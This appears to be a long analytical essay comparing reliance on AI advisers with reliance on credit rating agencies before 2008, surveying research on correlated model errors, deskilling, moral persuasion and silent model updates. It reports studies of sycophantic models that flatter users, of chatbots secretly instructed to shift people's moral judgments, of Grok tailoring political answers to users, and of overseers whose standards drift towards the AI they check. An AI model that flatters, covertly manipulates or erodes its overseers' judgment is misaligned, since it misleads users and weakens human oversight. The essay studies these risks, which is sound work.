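In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and a version of xAI's Grok, on ten sets of questions, asking each model every question five times. They scored each pair of models on a scale where 0 means no more shared error than expected and 1 is the maximum possible. To allow for tempting wrong answers, they measured how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other 36 models.

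The average score was about 0.14, so shared errors remained after this stricter correction. The score is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' percentages. It also combines two effects, since two models can score highly by failing on the same difficult questions or by choosing the same wrong answers.

Tieman and Markou then tried to predict which models would share errors. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers' meanings. The comparison didn't help, since models whose answers differed most in meaning shared about as many errors as models whose answers were most alike.

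Comparing the texts' patterns worked better. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its repetitions, so two texts that compress unusually well together must have patterns in common. After adjusting for similarity in the texts' mix of characters, Tieman and Markou found that shared error fell from 0.167 among the most similar models to 0.086 among the least similar. The relationship was modest but was in the same direction on all ten sets of questions. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore cut shared errors by up to half, though nobody has yet tested whether this would improve institutions' decisions.

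Some signs of shared error come from the tests themselves. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, asked whether models tend to succeed or fail on the same groups of questions, as they would if they lacked the same knowledge. Across 24 models and 500 questions, the strongest pattern apart from general skill was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies and so appeared to know the answers to questions whose correct option was A.

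Ali moved the answer options to different letters and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements. Most of the pattern disappeared. The rest was barely significant and came mainly from pairs of near-identical models, such as two successive versions of Llama.

When Ali repeatedly put questions to a single model, errors clustered only if the questions shared a random seed or a prompt. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so questions with the same seed get the same sequence of random numbers. The shared prompts contained worked examples, and one model copied the answer letters from them. Two banks that use the same vendor's standard prompt might therefore share errors caused by it.

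Ali's results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, because two models can choose the same wrong answer to a question without failing on whole groups of related questions. But Ali's results are a reason to vary the order of the options and the wording of the prompt before concluding that two models lack the same knowledge. The models Ali tested were mostly small and old, so the results may not apply to the models banks buy now.

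### AI traders in a simulated market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) used language models as traders to study what happens when shared errors move prices, which multiple-choice tests cannot show.

The researchers first gave seven models 64 trading situations that differed in recent price trends, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value and sells when it is above. They estimated how much of each model's trading this gap explained, then measured whether the unexplained remainders were correlated across models.

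The unexplained parts of the models' trades were correlated, more strongly among models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging the seven models' trades could remove only about half of the variance in the unexplained part, however many copies of them traded. Averaging two independent traders would remove about as much. The comparison used only 21 pairs drawn from seven models, so the link with ability is less certain than the one Kim and colleagues found.

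Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest used one language model, a version of either Claude or Gemini. They measured success by the average distance between the market price and the true value.

The AI traders improved the market because they received a roughly accurate estimate of the true value and traded towards it. The larger their share of the market, the closer the price stayed to that value. Similar behaviour is useful when the shared information is good. An accurate rating that every investor trusted would also have kept prices close to true value.

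In the last experiment, every AI trader also received eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was vague and mixed, every trade still moved the price in the right direction. When all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error in an all-AI market rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The share of trades in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for the smaller Claude model and 42% for the larger one.

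This experiment is weaker evidence of shared error than it appears from the numbers. The commentary misled the traders and also instructed them to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the result comes from traders following instructions. Human traders might also have believed eight unanimous reports, but the experiment had no human group for comparison. Each market contained only one language model, so the experiment could not show whether a mixture of models would have resisted better.

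The experiment shows how different models could fail together even if their own errors were independent. If they all read the same false news, they can reach the same false conclusion. The rating agencies had the same problem with their shared data on house prices.

### What a second model is worth

Suppose Bank A and Bank B use different models to assess the same loans, and each model misjudges 10% of them. The formula for the chance that two loans both default also gives the chance that both models misjudge a given loan.

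| Error correlation | Both models wrong | Chance that B's model is right when A's is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Nobody has measured the correlation between different models' errors in real lending decisions. Kim and colleagues' figure of 0.65 for résumés and the value of about 0.5 implied by Ross and colleagues' trading test suggest that it could be substantial. If each model erred on 10% of loans and the correlation were 0.5, two banks with different models would make the same mistake on 5.5% of loans, compared with 10% if they shared one model and 1% if their models' errors were independent.

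Using models from different suppliers gives banks some protection against shared errors, but much less than the number of suppliers suggests. That protection may also shrink as models improve, because Kim and colleagues found that stronger models behaved more alike, as did Ross and colleagues. Each bank has good reason to choose the most accurate model it can afford. If all banks do so, they may make fewer mistakes overall, but they will share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

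A second model still seems a better check than asking the first one again. Ding (2026) analysed tests in which models answered the same difficult science questions 50 times, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, its majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Ali found that checking one small model's answers for agreement with two larger models identified its errors better than asking it 100 times. But a second company's model can repeat the error. In a smaller check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance, at least among the less powerful versions.

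Real institutions may differ more than these tests suggest. The researchers gave every model the same questions, while banks have their own customers, records and instructions. Many of the firms in the Cambridge survey also customized models or developed some systems themselves. Private data could lead two banks using the same model to different conclusions, though shared news or a shared vendor could also lead banks using different models to similar ones. A bank can check whether two models make the same errors by testing them on the same past cases, whose outcomes are known, and counting the mistakes they have in common.

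### Advice without an answer key

Most of the evidence comes from questions with one correct answer. Institutions also ask AI for advice on questions without one, such as how to word a policy or whether a decision is fair to customers. Researchers can measure whether models give similar advice on these questions, but they can't easily determine whether the models share an error.

Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's did. *Artificial Hivemind*, cited by Tieman and Markou, also found strong similarity in models' open-ended answers. An organization that asks three models for ideas may therefore get less variety than it would from three people.

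Similar answers are not necessarily wrong, and in Tieman and Markou's tests similarity in meaning was a poor guide to shared error.

Moral advice is even harder to test. If ten models all recommend keeping a promise, they may share a bias from their training, or there may be a good reason to keep it. Kim and colleagues could calculate errors on résumés only by treating their own ratings as correct. Doing the same with moral questions would measure how far the models' answers depart from one group's values, and using another group's values could produce a different error correlation from the same answers.

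## Whether AI advice weakens the judgment of those who must check it

Bad advice does less harm if the person receiving it can tell that it is bad. Buyers of AAA securities may have missed bad ratings because they never learned to check them, didn't use that skill or lost it. People who work with AI can miss bad advice for the same three reasons. Researchers can study these causes more directly than they could from bond prices, by taking the AI away and watching what people do without it.

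### Skills that people never acquire

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers completed a learning task, some with AI and some without. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they had not finished the task significantly faster. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a larger trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse on an exam without it.

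Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in a randomly chosen half of the rooms could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays unaided.

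The results probably differ partly because people used AI differently. Contractor and Reyes read the students' chat logs and found that 61% of AI users worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them. Most of the rest did both. Students who had AI do the work handed in better essays at first but had no advantage a week later.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found the reverse pattern of use. In one of their three trials, people solved fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. Of the people offered the assistant, 61% said they used it mainly to get answers.

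| Group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never offered AI | 77% | 7% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Offered AI but did not use it | 89% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so these differences may partly reflect existing differences between them. Those who ignored it may have been better at fractions, although all the groups had done about equally well on a short pretest. The random assignment supports a more modest conclusion, that people who had been offered AI solved fewer of the last three problems (71%, compared with 77% for the others).

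Incentives may explain why so many people in this trial asked for answers. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on solving problems correctly, whereas Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect their pay. Unlike an employee who only has to clear today's files, one who expects to have to judge a loan without AI next month has a reason to ask how the AI reached its conclusion.

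The effect may also depend on experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, also lists planned training in how to use the tool, so the assistant may not account for all of the improvement.

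Midwest Frontier AI reports that four law professors at the University of Minnesota compared about 100 students who used AI either from the start of a legal task or only as a final editor. Those who started with AI did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Because both groups used AI at some point, the trial is better evidence about when to use AI than about whether to use it.

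### Skills left unused

Liu and colleagues' trials also suggest that some people stop trying. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so someone who skipped a problem had chosen not to attempt it. In the first trial, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the last problems and solved 57%, while the others skipped 11% and solved 74%. Even if the AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in problems solved.

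That trial probably exaggerated the effect. It excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass by copying answers. The second trial, shown in the table, screened participants with the unaided pretest instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

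People can also fail to use their skills while the AI is still available. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right decision. Incorrect advice made them less accurate than their baseline, so some gave up correct judgments they could have made alone.

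The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check, so human review may be weakest on the complicated cases where an institution most wants it. Investors had the same problem with mortgage securities, whose ratings were hard to check.

Seeing an AI's reasoning may not help people judge its advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors made a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and then tried again. When the model's answer was biased, the doctors' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. But the estimate of the effect is extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio anywhere between 6 and almost 5,900. An unchanged answer can also mean that a doctor rightly ignored the model.

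### Skills that people lose

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

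The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The later group was slightly younger and included more men, but after adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

These doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so it would be surprising if they had lost a skill in three months. They may instead have kept the skill but watched the screen less carefully on days without AI because they had become used to its markers. Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with AI, so other changes at the centres may also have contributed to the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025),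 cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused it.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

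| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors showed no lasting gain or loss of skill from using AI once Pedersen and colleagues took account of which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The group's average had stayed somewhat higher because the doctors who found the fewest polyps did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a small loss, but a loss as large as the one in Poland is unlikely. The two studies used different AI systems and measures of success. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI, while the Polish ones alternated between working with and without it, which could explain the different results if the Polish doctors did worse because they paid less attention.

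If skills do fade, institutions may find it hard to stop using AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models a market in which investors' own judgment gets worse while they rely on AI. Suppose a bank's analysts misjudge 12% of loans and an AI misjudges 10%, so the bank switches to the AI. After years without practice, the analysts would misjudge 18%. If the AI's error rate then rises to 15%, the bank would still keep it, even though the analysts would have done better at their original 12%. Meng and Chen assume this decline in skill rather than measuring it, and the colonoscopy studies don't settle how quickly it would happen.

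### When the advice is moral or political

On moral questions, AI can affect both what people consider a good answer and how hard they look for one. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o and had each of 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of them. One chatbot argued from moral rules, such as a rule against harming an innocent person. The other argued from consequences, favouring whatever did the most good overall.

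In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, and in the other half it would not. The standard method uses the share of harmful acts that someone rejects when the benefit is small (*a*) and when it is large (*b*). It scores their leaning towards consequences as *a* − *b* and towards rules as *b* / (1 − (*a* − *b*)). Someone who rejects 90% of the acts with small benefits and 60% of those with large ones scores 0.3 on consequences and about 0.86 on rules.

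Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and 0.98 in their leaning towards consequences. Two weeks later, when people judged the dilemmas alone, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. But the 20 dilemmas were the same as before, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

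In a second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and gun restrictions, which the chatbots had not been told to discuss. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, and people with a stronger leaning were less willing to vote for any of the 11. The other chatbot had no such effect. The effect on policy support is indirect because it depends on a statistical link between moral leaning and policy views, so it is weaker evidence than a direct difference in support between the groups would be.

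*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such influence. The 53 participants rated the immorality of acts from 1 to 9, then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. For acts that people had judged harshly, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts they had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

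Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests, but does not prove, that they did not notice the persuasion. The influence was fairly narrow, with little lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation.

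Ordinary AI advisers are not usually instructed to change people's morals. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined 1,500 people's decisions across 30 tasks, including whether to support public policies. In every task, the model was more agreeable than disagreeable and tended to favour what the person was already inclined to do. Such an adviser might reinforce officials' different views instead of leading them all to the same one.

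A model does not always give its users the same moral advice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that their verdicts on the same conflict changed considerably when someone described it from a different point of view. Two officials who describe a dispute from opposite sides might therefore get opposite advice, which would make their errors less correlated but the advice no better.

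People often change their minds when a model disagrees with them. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a moral dilemma after reading a model's counterargument. How far AI moves its users towards a common view therefore depends on how often it challenges them and whether it challenges them all in the same direction.

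### When the overseer's standards come from the adviser

Before 2008, better analytical skills alone would not have enabled a bank supervisor to catch a wrong credit rating. Suppose an examiner visited an American bank that owned $100 million of AAA tranches of CDOs. Under the 2001 rule, the bank passed if it had $1.6 million of capital for them. If the tranches deserved a BBB rating, the right figure was $8 million. The examiner could check whether the bank had applied the rating correctly, but the calculation would not have revealed an error in the rating because it used the rating as the measure of safety. Regulators could override a rating they considered wrong, but they needed an independent opinion of the risk to do so.

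An official who oversees AI advice could end up in a similar position even if no rule requires it. The table shows how this might happen.

| Step | Bank supervisors and ratings | Officials and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The overseer consults the adviser | Capital rules used the agencies' grades | Regulators report using commercial AI models |
| The adviser shapes the overseer's standard | The rules treated highly rated securities as safe | Experiments show it can happen, but with members of the public and chatbots built to take a side |
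| The overseer judges advice by that standard | Examiners compared a bank's capital with the grades of its securities | Conjecture |
| Mistakes pass, and approval looks like a second opinion | Banks met their requirements while holding too little capital | Conjecture |

The evidence for the first step comes from the Cambridge survey of AI in finance. Going by its figures, a regulator and a firm picked at random from the survey would both use OpenAI's models about 36% of the time. But a regulator that uses a model only to summarize long documents does not get its idea of a safe bank from that model. The risk is greater when examiners and the bank ask the same model whether the bank's lending is sound, and figures on suppliers don't measure how often this happens.

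The second step is plausible for officials, but these experiments did not test it. Officials may be harder to persuade than volunteers in a short study because they have training, written rules and colleagues who disagree with them. But they may consult an AI daily for years, far longer than anyone in the experiments did.

An invented example shows the effect the last two steps would have. An AI gives an agency 100 recommendations, 10 of them bad, and an official with independent standards catches 7 of the bad ones. Over time, the official comes to share the mistaken assumptions behind 5 of the 10 and can no longer recognize those 5 as bad. The official still catches 70% of the other 5, or 3.5 on average, so the average number of bad recommendations that pass rises from 3 to 6.5.

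The agency's records would show the official correcting the AI half as often as before. A manager could conclude that the AI had improved and needed less supervision. To check whether the official's judgment had weakened instead, the agency could ask the official to review old cases that experienced colleagues had decided before anyone used the AI. It could also have officials write down their own judgment before seeing the AI's. That would help prevent careless agreement, but it would not help if the AI had already changed the official's standards.

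An official in this position might also be less aware of the problem than bank supervisors were. The reliance on ratings was written into the capital rules, where anyone could read it, but an official's sense of what is fair could move towards a chatbot's without any document recording the change.

### Is it wrong to rely on someone else's judgment?

The philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin discusses the rating agencies in *Communicating virtues*, a chapter on what he calls outsourcing epistemic responsibility, which means relying on someone else to find out what is true. People constantly do this with doctors, accountants and lawyers because they lack the time, skill and money to investigate everything themselves. De Bruin writes that this is "not wrong" as long as they choose their sources carefully.

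De Bruin proposes two tests for whether it is safe to rely on an organization. First, it must be a trustworthy source on the subject and tell its users something they did not already know. Second, relying on it must have no undesirable side effects, such as discouraging everyone else from investigating. He sets a higher standard when a government makes one source official. Its trustworthiness must then be beyond rational doubt.

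De Bruin thinks the rating agencies failed. They kept their methods secret, issuers could shop for the best rating, and the law gave investors little reason to assess credit risk themselves. He blames governments more than the agencies, because governments forced investors to depend on firms whose reliability was hard to judge. In *Information as a Condition of Justice in Financial Markets* (2017), he argues for deregulating the market for ratings.

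De Bruin also argues that ratings added little, because public information could predict defaults about as well. This point is weaker, because even if every investor could have worked out a similar grade from public data, a small fund saved money by letting an agency do it.

He still holds the investors partly responsible. UBS had the resources to compare the agencies' record on mortgage securities with their record on corporate bonds, and its staff knew that the agencies had less experience with mortgage securities. An agency could deserve trust on one kind of debt but not on another. Likewise, finding an AI reliable at summarizing contracts gives a bank no reason to trust the AI's assessment of a borrower.

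De Bruin's account therefore allows some deference. A small bank that has tested a model on thousands of old loans, and knows how often it was wrong, can reasonably follow its advice on a new loan without redoing the analysis. Patients likewise trust surgeons whose methods they could not follow, if the surgeons have a good record. De Bruin might object that the model's workings are secret, since he argues against trusting organizations whose methods nobody can check, but secrecy matters more where there is no good record, as with much moral advice.

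His criticism of governments applies less to AI as long as banks can choose whether to use it and which model to consult. It would apply fully if a regulator made one model's judgment the official measure of a sound loan.

The test for side effects is harder for an individual user to apply. A bank can establish that a model is accurate, but it can't tell what will happen to the supply of good analysts if every other bank also adopts the model. Each bank may check the model properly and still contribute to a loss of independent judgment that none of them intended. Only someone who oversees the whole market, such as a regulator, can notice that loss.

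But the regulator can apply either test only if its standards are independent of the model. An official who learned from an AI what good advice looks like will probably judge the AI's advice to be good. Deference that was once checked can then become unchecked, even if the official still reviews every recommendation. To guard against this, an institution would have to repeat the test periodically with people who have not relied on the AI.

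## Where the comparison with AI advisers breaks down

### No law requires the advice

Under American capital rules in 2005, a bank could hold little capital against a mortgage security only if the security had a high rating, whatever the bank's own analysts thought. No comparable law makes a bank follow an AI's assessment of a loan, so a bank that loses confidence in a model can switch to another or stop using one.

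This freedom should make it easier to stop using a bad adviser, but law was only one reason institutions relied on ratings. Pension funds used them even where no rule required it, partly because they needed a standard that both sides of a contract would accept. An AI's verdict could become a standard in the same way. In *In re Detre's Estate*, a bond's rating helped trustees defend buying it. A manager may someday want to defend a decision by showing that a respected AI approved it, and a manager who had ignored the AI would lack that defence.

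Contracts seldom tie obligations to an AI's answer. When AIG was downgraded, rating triggers in its contracts required it to post collateral, but no one owes anything when a chatbot's assessment of a company changes.

AI agents act as well as advise, and they can act simultaneously without any contract. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents running on one model each had a job to place. Site A had room for six jobs and site B for two. When all nine agents saw the same record of an earlier success, they all chose A in every one of 24 runs. They completed six jobs in each run, although the two sites had room for eight.

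### Advisers that explain themselves and vary their answers

A user can ask an AI for its reasons, object to them and ask again. The rating agencies also published their methods and took questions, but an ordinary investor could hardly expect S&P to rerun its analysis on the assumption that house prices would fall. An AI can redo its analysis with a different assumption in minutes. If an error comes from a questionable assumption, a user who asks about that assumption has a fair chance of finding the error.

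A model's stated reasons are less helpful if they did not produce its verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the quick moral judgments of five model families with their judgments after extended reasoning. The extra reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts. In every family, it changed the ethical theory the model cited more often than it changed the verdict. The models may have been finding new justifications for verdicts they had already reached, although a verdict can also stay the same after more reasoning because it was sound.

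Objecting to an answer can also make it worse. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* cites earlier tests in which models often reversed their answers when a user challenged them. An official who wrongly doubts good advice may therefore lead the model to abandon it.

Variation in AI advisers' answers could keep institutions from all making the same mistake. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested how much models' verdicts vary, using 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Small changes to a story, such as a different location, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as verdicts changed when a model was given the same story again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Changing the instructions had an even larger effect, and a model gave the same verdict across three ways of posing the question in only 35.7% of cases.

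But institutions tend to standardize their questions, and answers to a standard question vary much less. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used identical prompts twice a day for 30 days to ask five chatbot configurations from three companies to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Two different configurations asked on the same day disagreed about whether an action was good or bad in about 4% of cases. Three of the five came from Anthropic, so a wider selection might have disagreed more.

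Some of the variation also depends on what the user wants to hear. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that xAI's Grok 3 took positions on abortion that averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones, on a scale where 0 was the most anti-abortion. Such an adviser would give different answers to users who disagree with each other, but if twenty banks all wanted to approve the same kind of loan, it would probably encourage all of them.

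### When the user pays

Issuers paid the agencies to rate their securities, and this conflict of interest did most to discredit the agencies. The conflict is absent when a model assesses a loan application, because the applicant does not pay the company whose model it is, so that company has no reason to please the applicant.

It creates a reason to please the user instead. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The models also judged 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had found the poster to be in the wrong. On average, they judged the poster not at fault in 51% of these cases.

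Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, who received either flattering or more critical advice about a personal conflict. Those who got flattering advice became more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the advice about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Companies that want returning customers therefore have a reason to keep their models agreeable. Consumer chatbots are especially likely to be warm and supportive, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026).

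The same problem has arisen in finance when the user controls or buys the assessment. Banks' own models understated the risk of their loans, and insurers bought generous private ratings. Still, a bank has some reason to want the truth because it loses money on bad loans, while someone who asks an AI whether to apologize to a friend may never learn that the answer was wrong.

### Cheaper second opinions

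Buyers of AAA securities had little reason to check a rating because the analysis cost more than it could save. In the earlier example, telling a good pool from a bad one saved an AAA investor only $9,000. If an AI could do the analysis for $500, the check would be well worth the money. This lower cost may be the best reason to expect AI to improve on ratings, since the high cost of analysis made it sensible to rely on them.

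The benefit depends on what the buyers use for the check. If fifty funds run the same model on the same data, they get the same opinion fifty times. A different company's model adds something, but probably much less than a fully independent judge would, given the measured error correlations. The check is most valuable when it brings in new evidence, such as individual loan records that the original adviser never examined.

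### Advice that no default exposes

Bad mortgage ratings lasted only a few years. Borrowers missed payments, prices fell, and eventually anyone could count how many AAA securities had failed. Moral and policy advice often has no such test. Vasilyev's chatbots estimated the effects of presidential actions over 50 years, and there are no correct scores to compare with theirs. Vasilyev points out that the chatbots' agreement does not show they were right, because models trained on similar data may share the same errors.

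This makes the AI case worse than the ratings case, though not for all policy advice. If an AI predicts that a law will reduce unemployment by two percentage points, later statistics can show that it was wrong. The problem is hardest when people disagree about what a good result would be.

Credit ratings can be checked against default rates, but moral advice has no comparable measure, whether it comes from a person or an AI. Human advisers have disagreed with one another, though, which gave people a reason to reconsider advice they might otherwise have accepted. If most advisers came to use the same model, they would disagree less, and people would be less likely to notice a mistake.

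### One adviser in many fields

The rating agencies mainly assessed whether borrowers would repay, but the same AI model may evaluate loans for a bank, help a hospital write its ethics policy and advise a ministry on housing. A fault in the model could therefore affect institutions that do no business with each other and have different regulators.

Some faults affect more subjects than others. A gap in a model's knowledge of farm loans will mainly cause mistakes about farm loans, but a general tendency, such as agreeing with the user, could affect every field. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found a small example of a tendency spreading between subjects. When Grok had information about a user's position on abortion, its answers about guns also leaned towards that user's side. None of the other assistants tested did this.

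### When an update changes everyone's advice

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

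Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead. One likely cause of the flattery was a change in training that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Afterwards it acknowledged its responsibility "with so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

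When a rating agency changed its ratings, it published the new grade of each security, but a chatbot user may not know that the model has changed. Vasilyev identified three changes in a single month that left little or no trace in the chatbots' interfaces. After Mistral moved the test account to a new system, the average strength of the chatbot's scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5 points and its confidence dropped sharply, yet the main visible sign was a renamed option. The new scores were also 40% closer to the average of the other four configurations, so an update by one company can make different companies' advice more alike.

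The change can be much larger. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5's behaviour in long conversations in August and October 2025, using the same model name in OpenAI's API both times. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Moral advice can shift too. A study by Naser, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), traced changes in moral values across successive versions of 14 models.

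Institutions can partly protect themselves by choosing a fixed version of a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI companies and found that all of them offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a full list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the model behind it. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one the company had tested.

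A fixed version also doesn't last forever. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) emphasizes that suppliers alone decide when to replace or withdraw a model. Researchers can no longer query Grok 3, for example, to repeat the political tests. Still, if customers move to a new version at different times, those who move first may discover a fault before it reaches the rest.

Simultaneous updates can also correct errors quickly. OpenAI corrected its mistake for everyone within about five days, while many false AAA grades stood for years. The correction also didn't force anyone to sell anything. A sudden change of advice is most dangerous when people have already made large commitments based on the old advice.

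### Can a better shared adviser lead to worse choices?

An institution might accept the risk of shared errors if the AI were more accurate than its own staff. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that two firms can each have good reason to choose the more accurate adviser and still make worse decisions as a pair, even without a sudden shock.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two firms each hire one of three candidates, and chance decides which firm hires first. One candidate is strong and is worth $100,000 more to a firm than either of the others. A firm can ask its own recruiters, who rank the strong candidate first 60% of the time, or use an algorithm that does so 80% of the time. A mistaken ranking puts the strong candidate last. The two firms' recruiters make mistakes independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same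 ranking.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the strong candidate 80% of the time. If both use their recruiters, both teams miss the strong candidate 40% × 40% = 16% of the time, so one of the firms hires the candidate 84% of the time.

| What the firms use | Chance that one hires the strong candidate | Average gain per firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both use recruiters | 84% | $42,000 each |
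| One uses each method | 92% | $56,000 with the algorithm, $36,000 with recruiters |
| Both use the algorithm | 80% | $40,000 each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both have reason to switch even if no law requires it. Switching from recruiters to the algorithm raises a firm's average gain from $42,000 to $56,000 if the other firm uses recruiters, and from $36,000 to $40,000 if the other uses the algorithm. But once both have switched, each gains an average of $2,000 less than if both had kept their recruiters.

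The trap exists only if the algorithm is moderately better than the recruiters, which in the example means an accuracy between 75% and 84%. Above that range, the firms do better by sharing the algorithm than by both using recruiters. Below it, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm would rather keep its recruiters.

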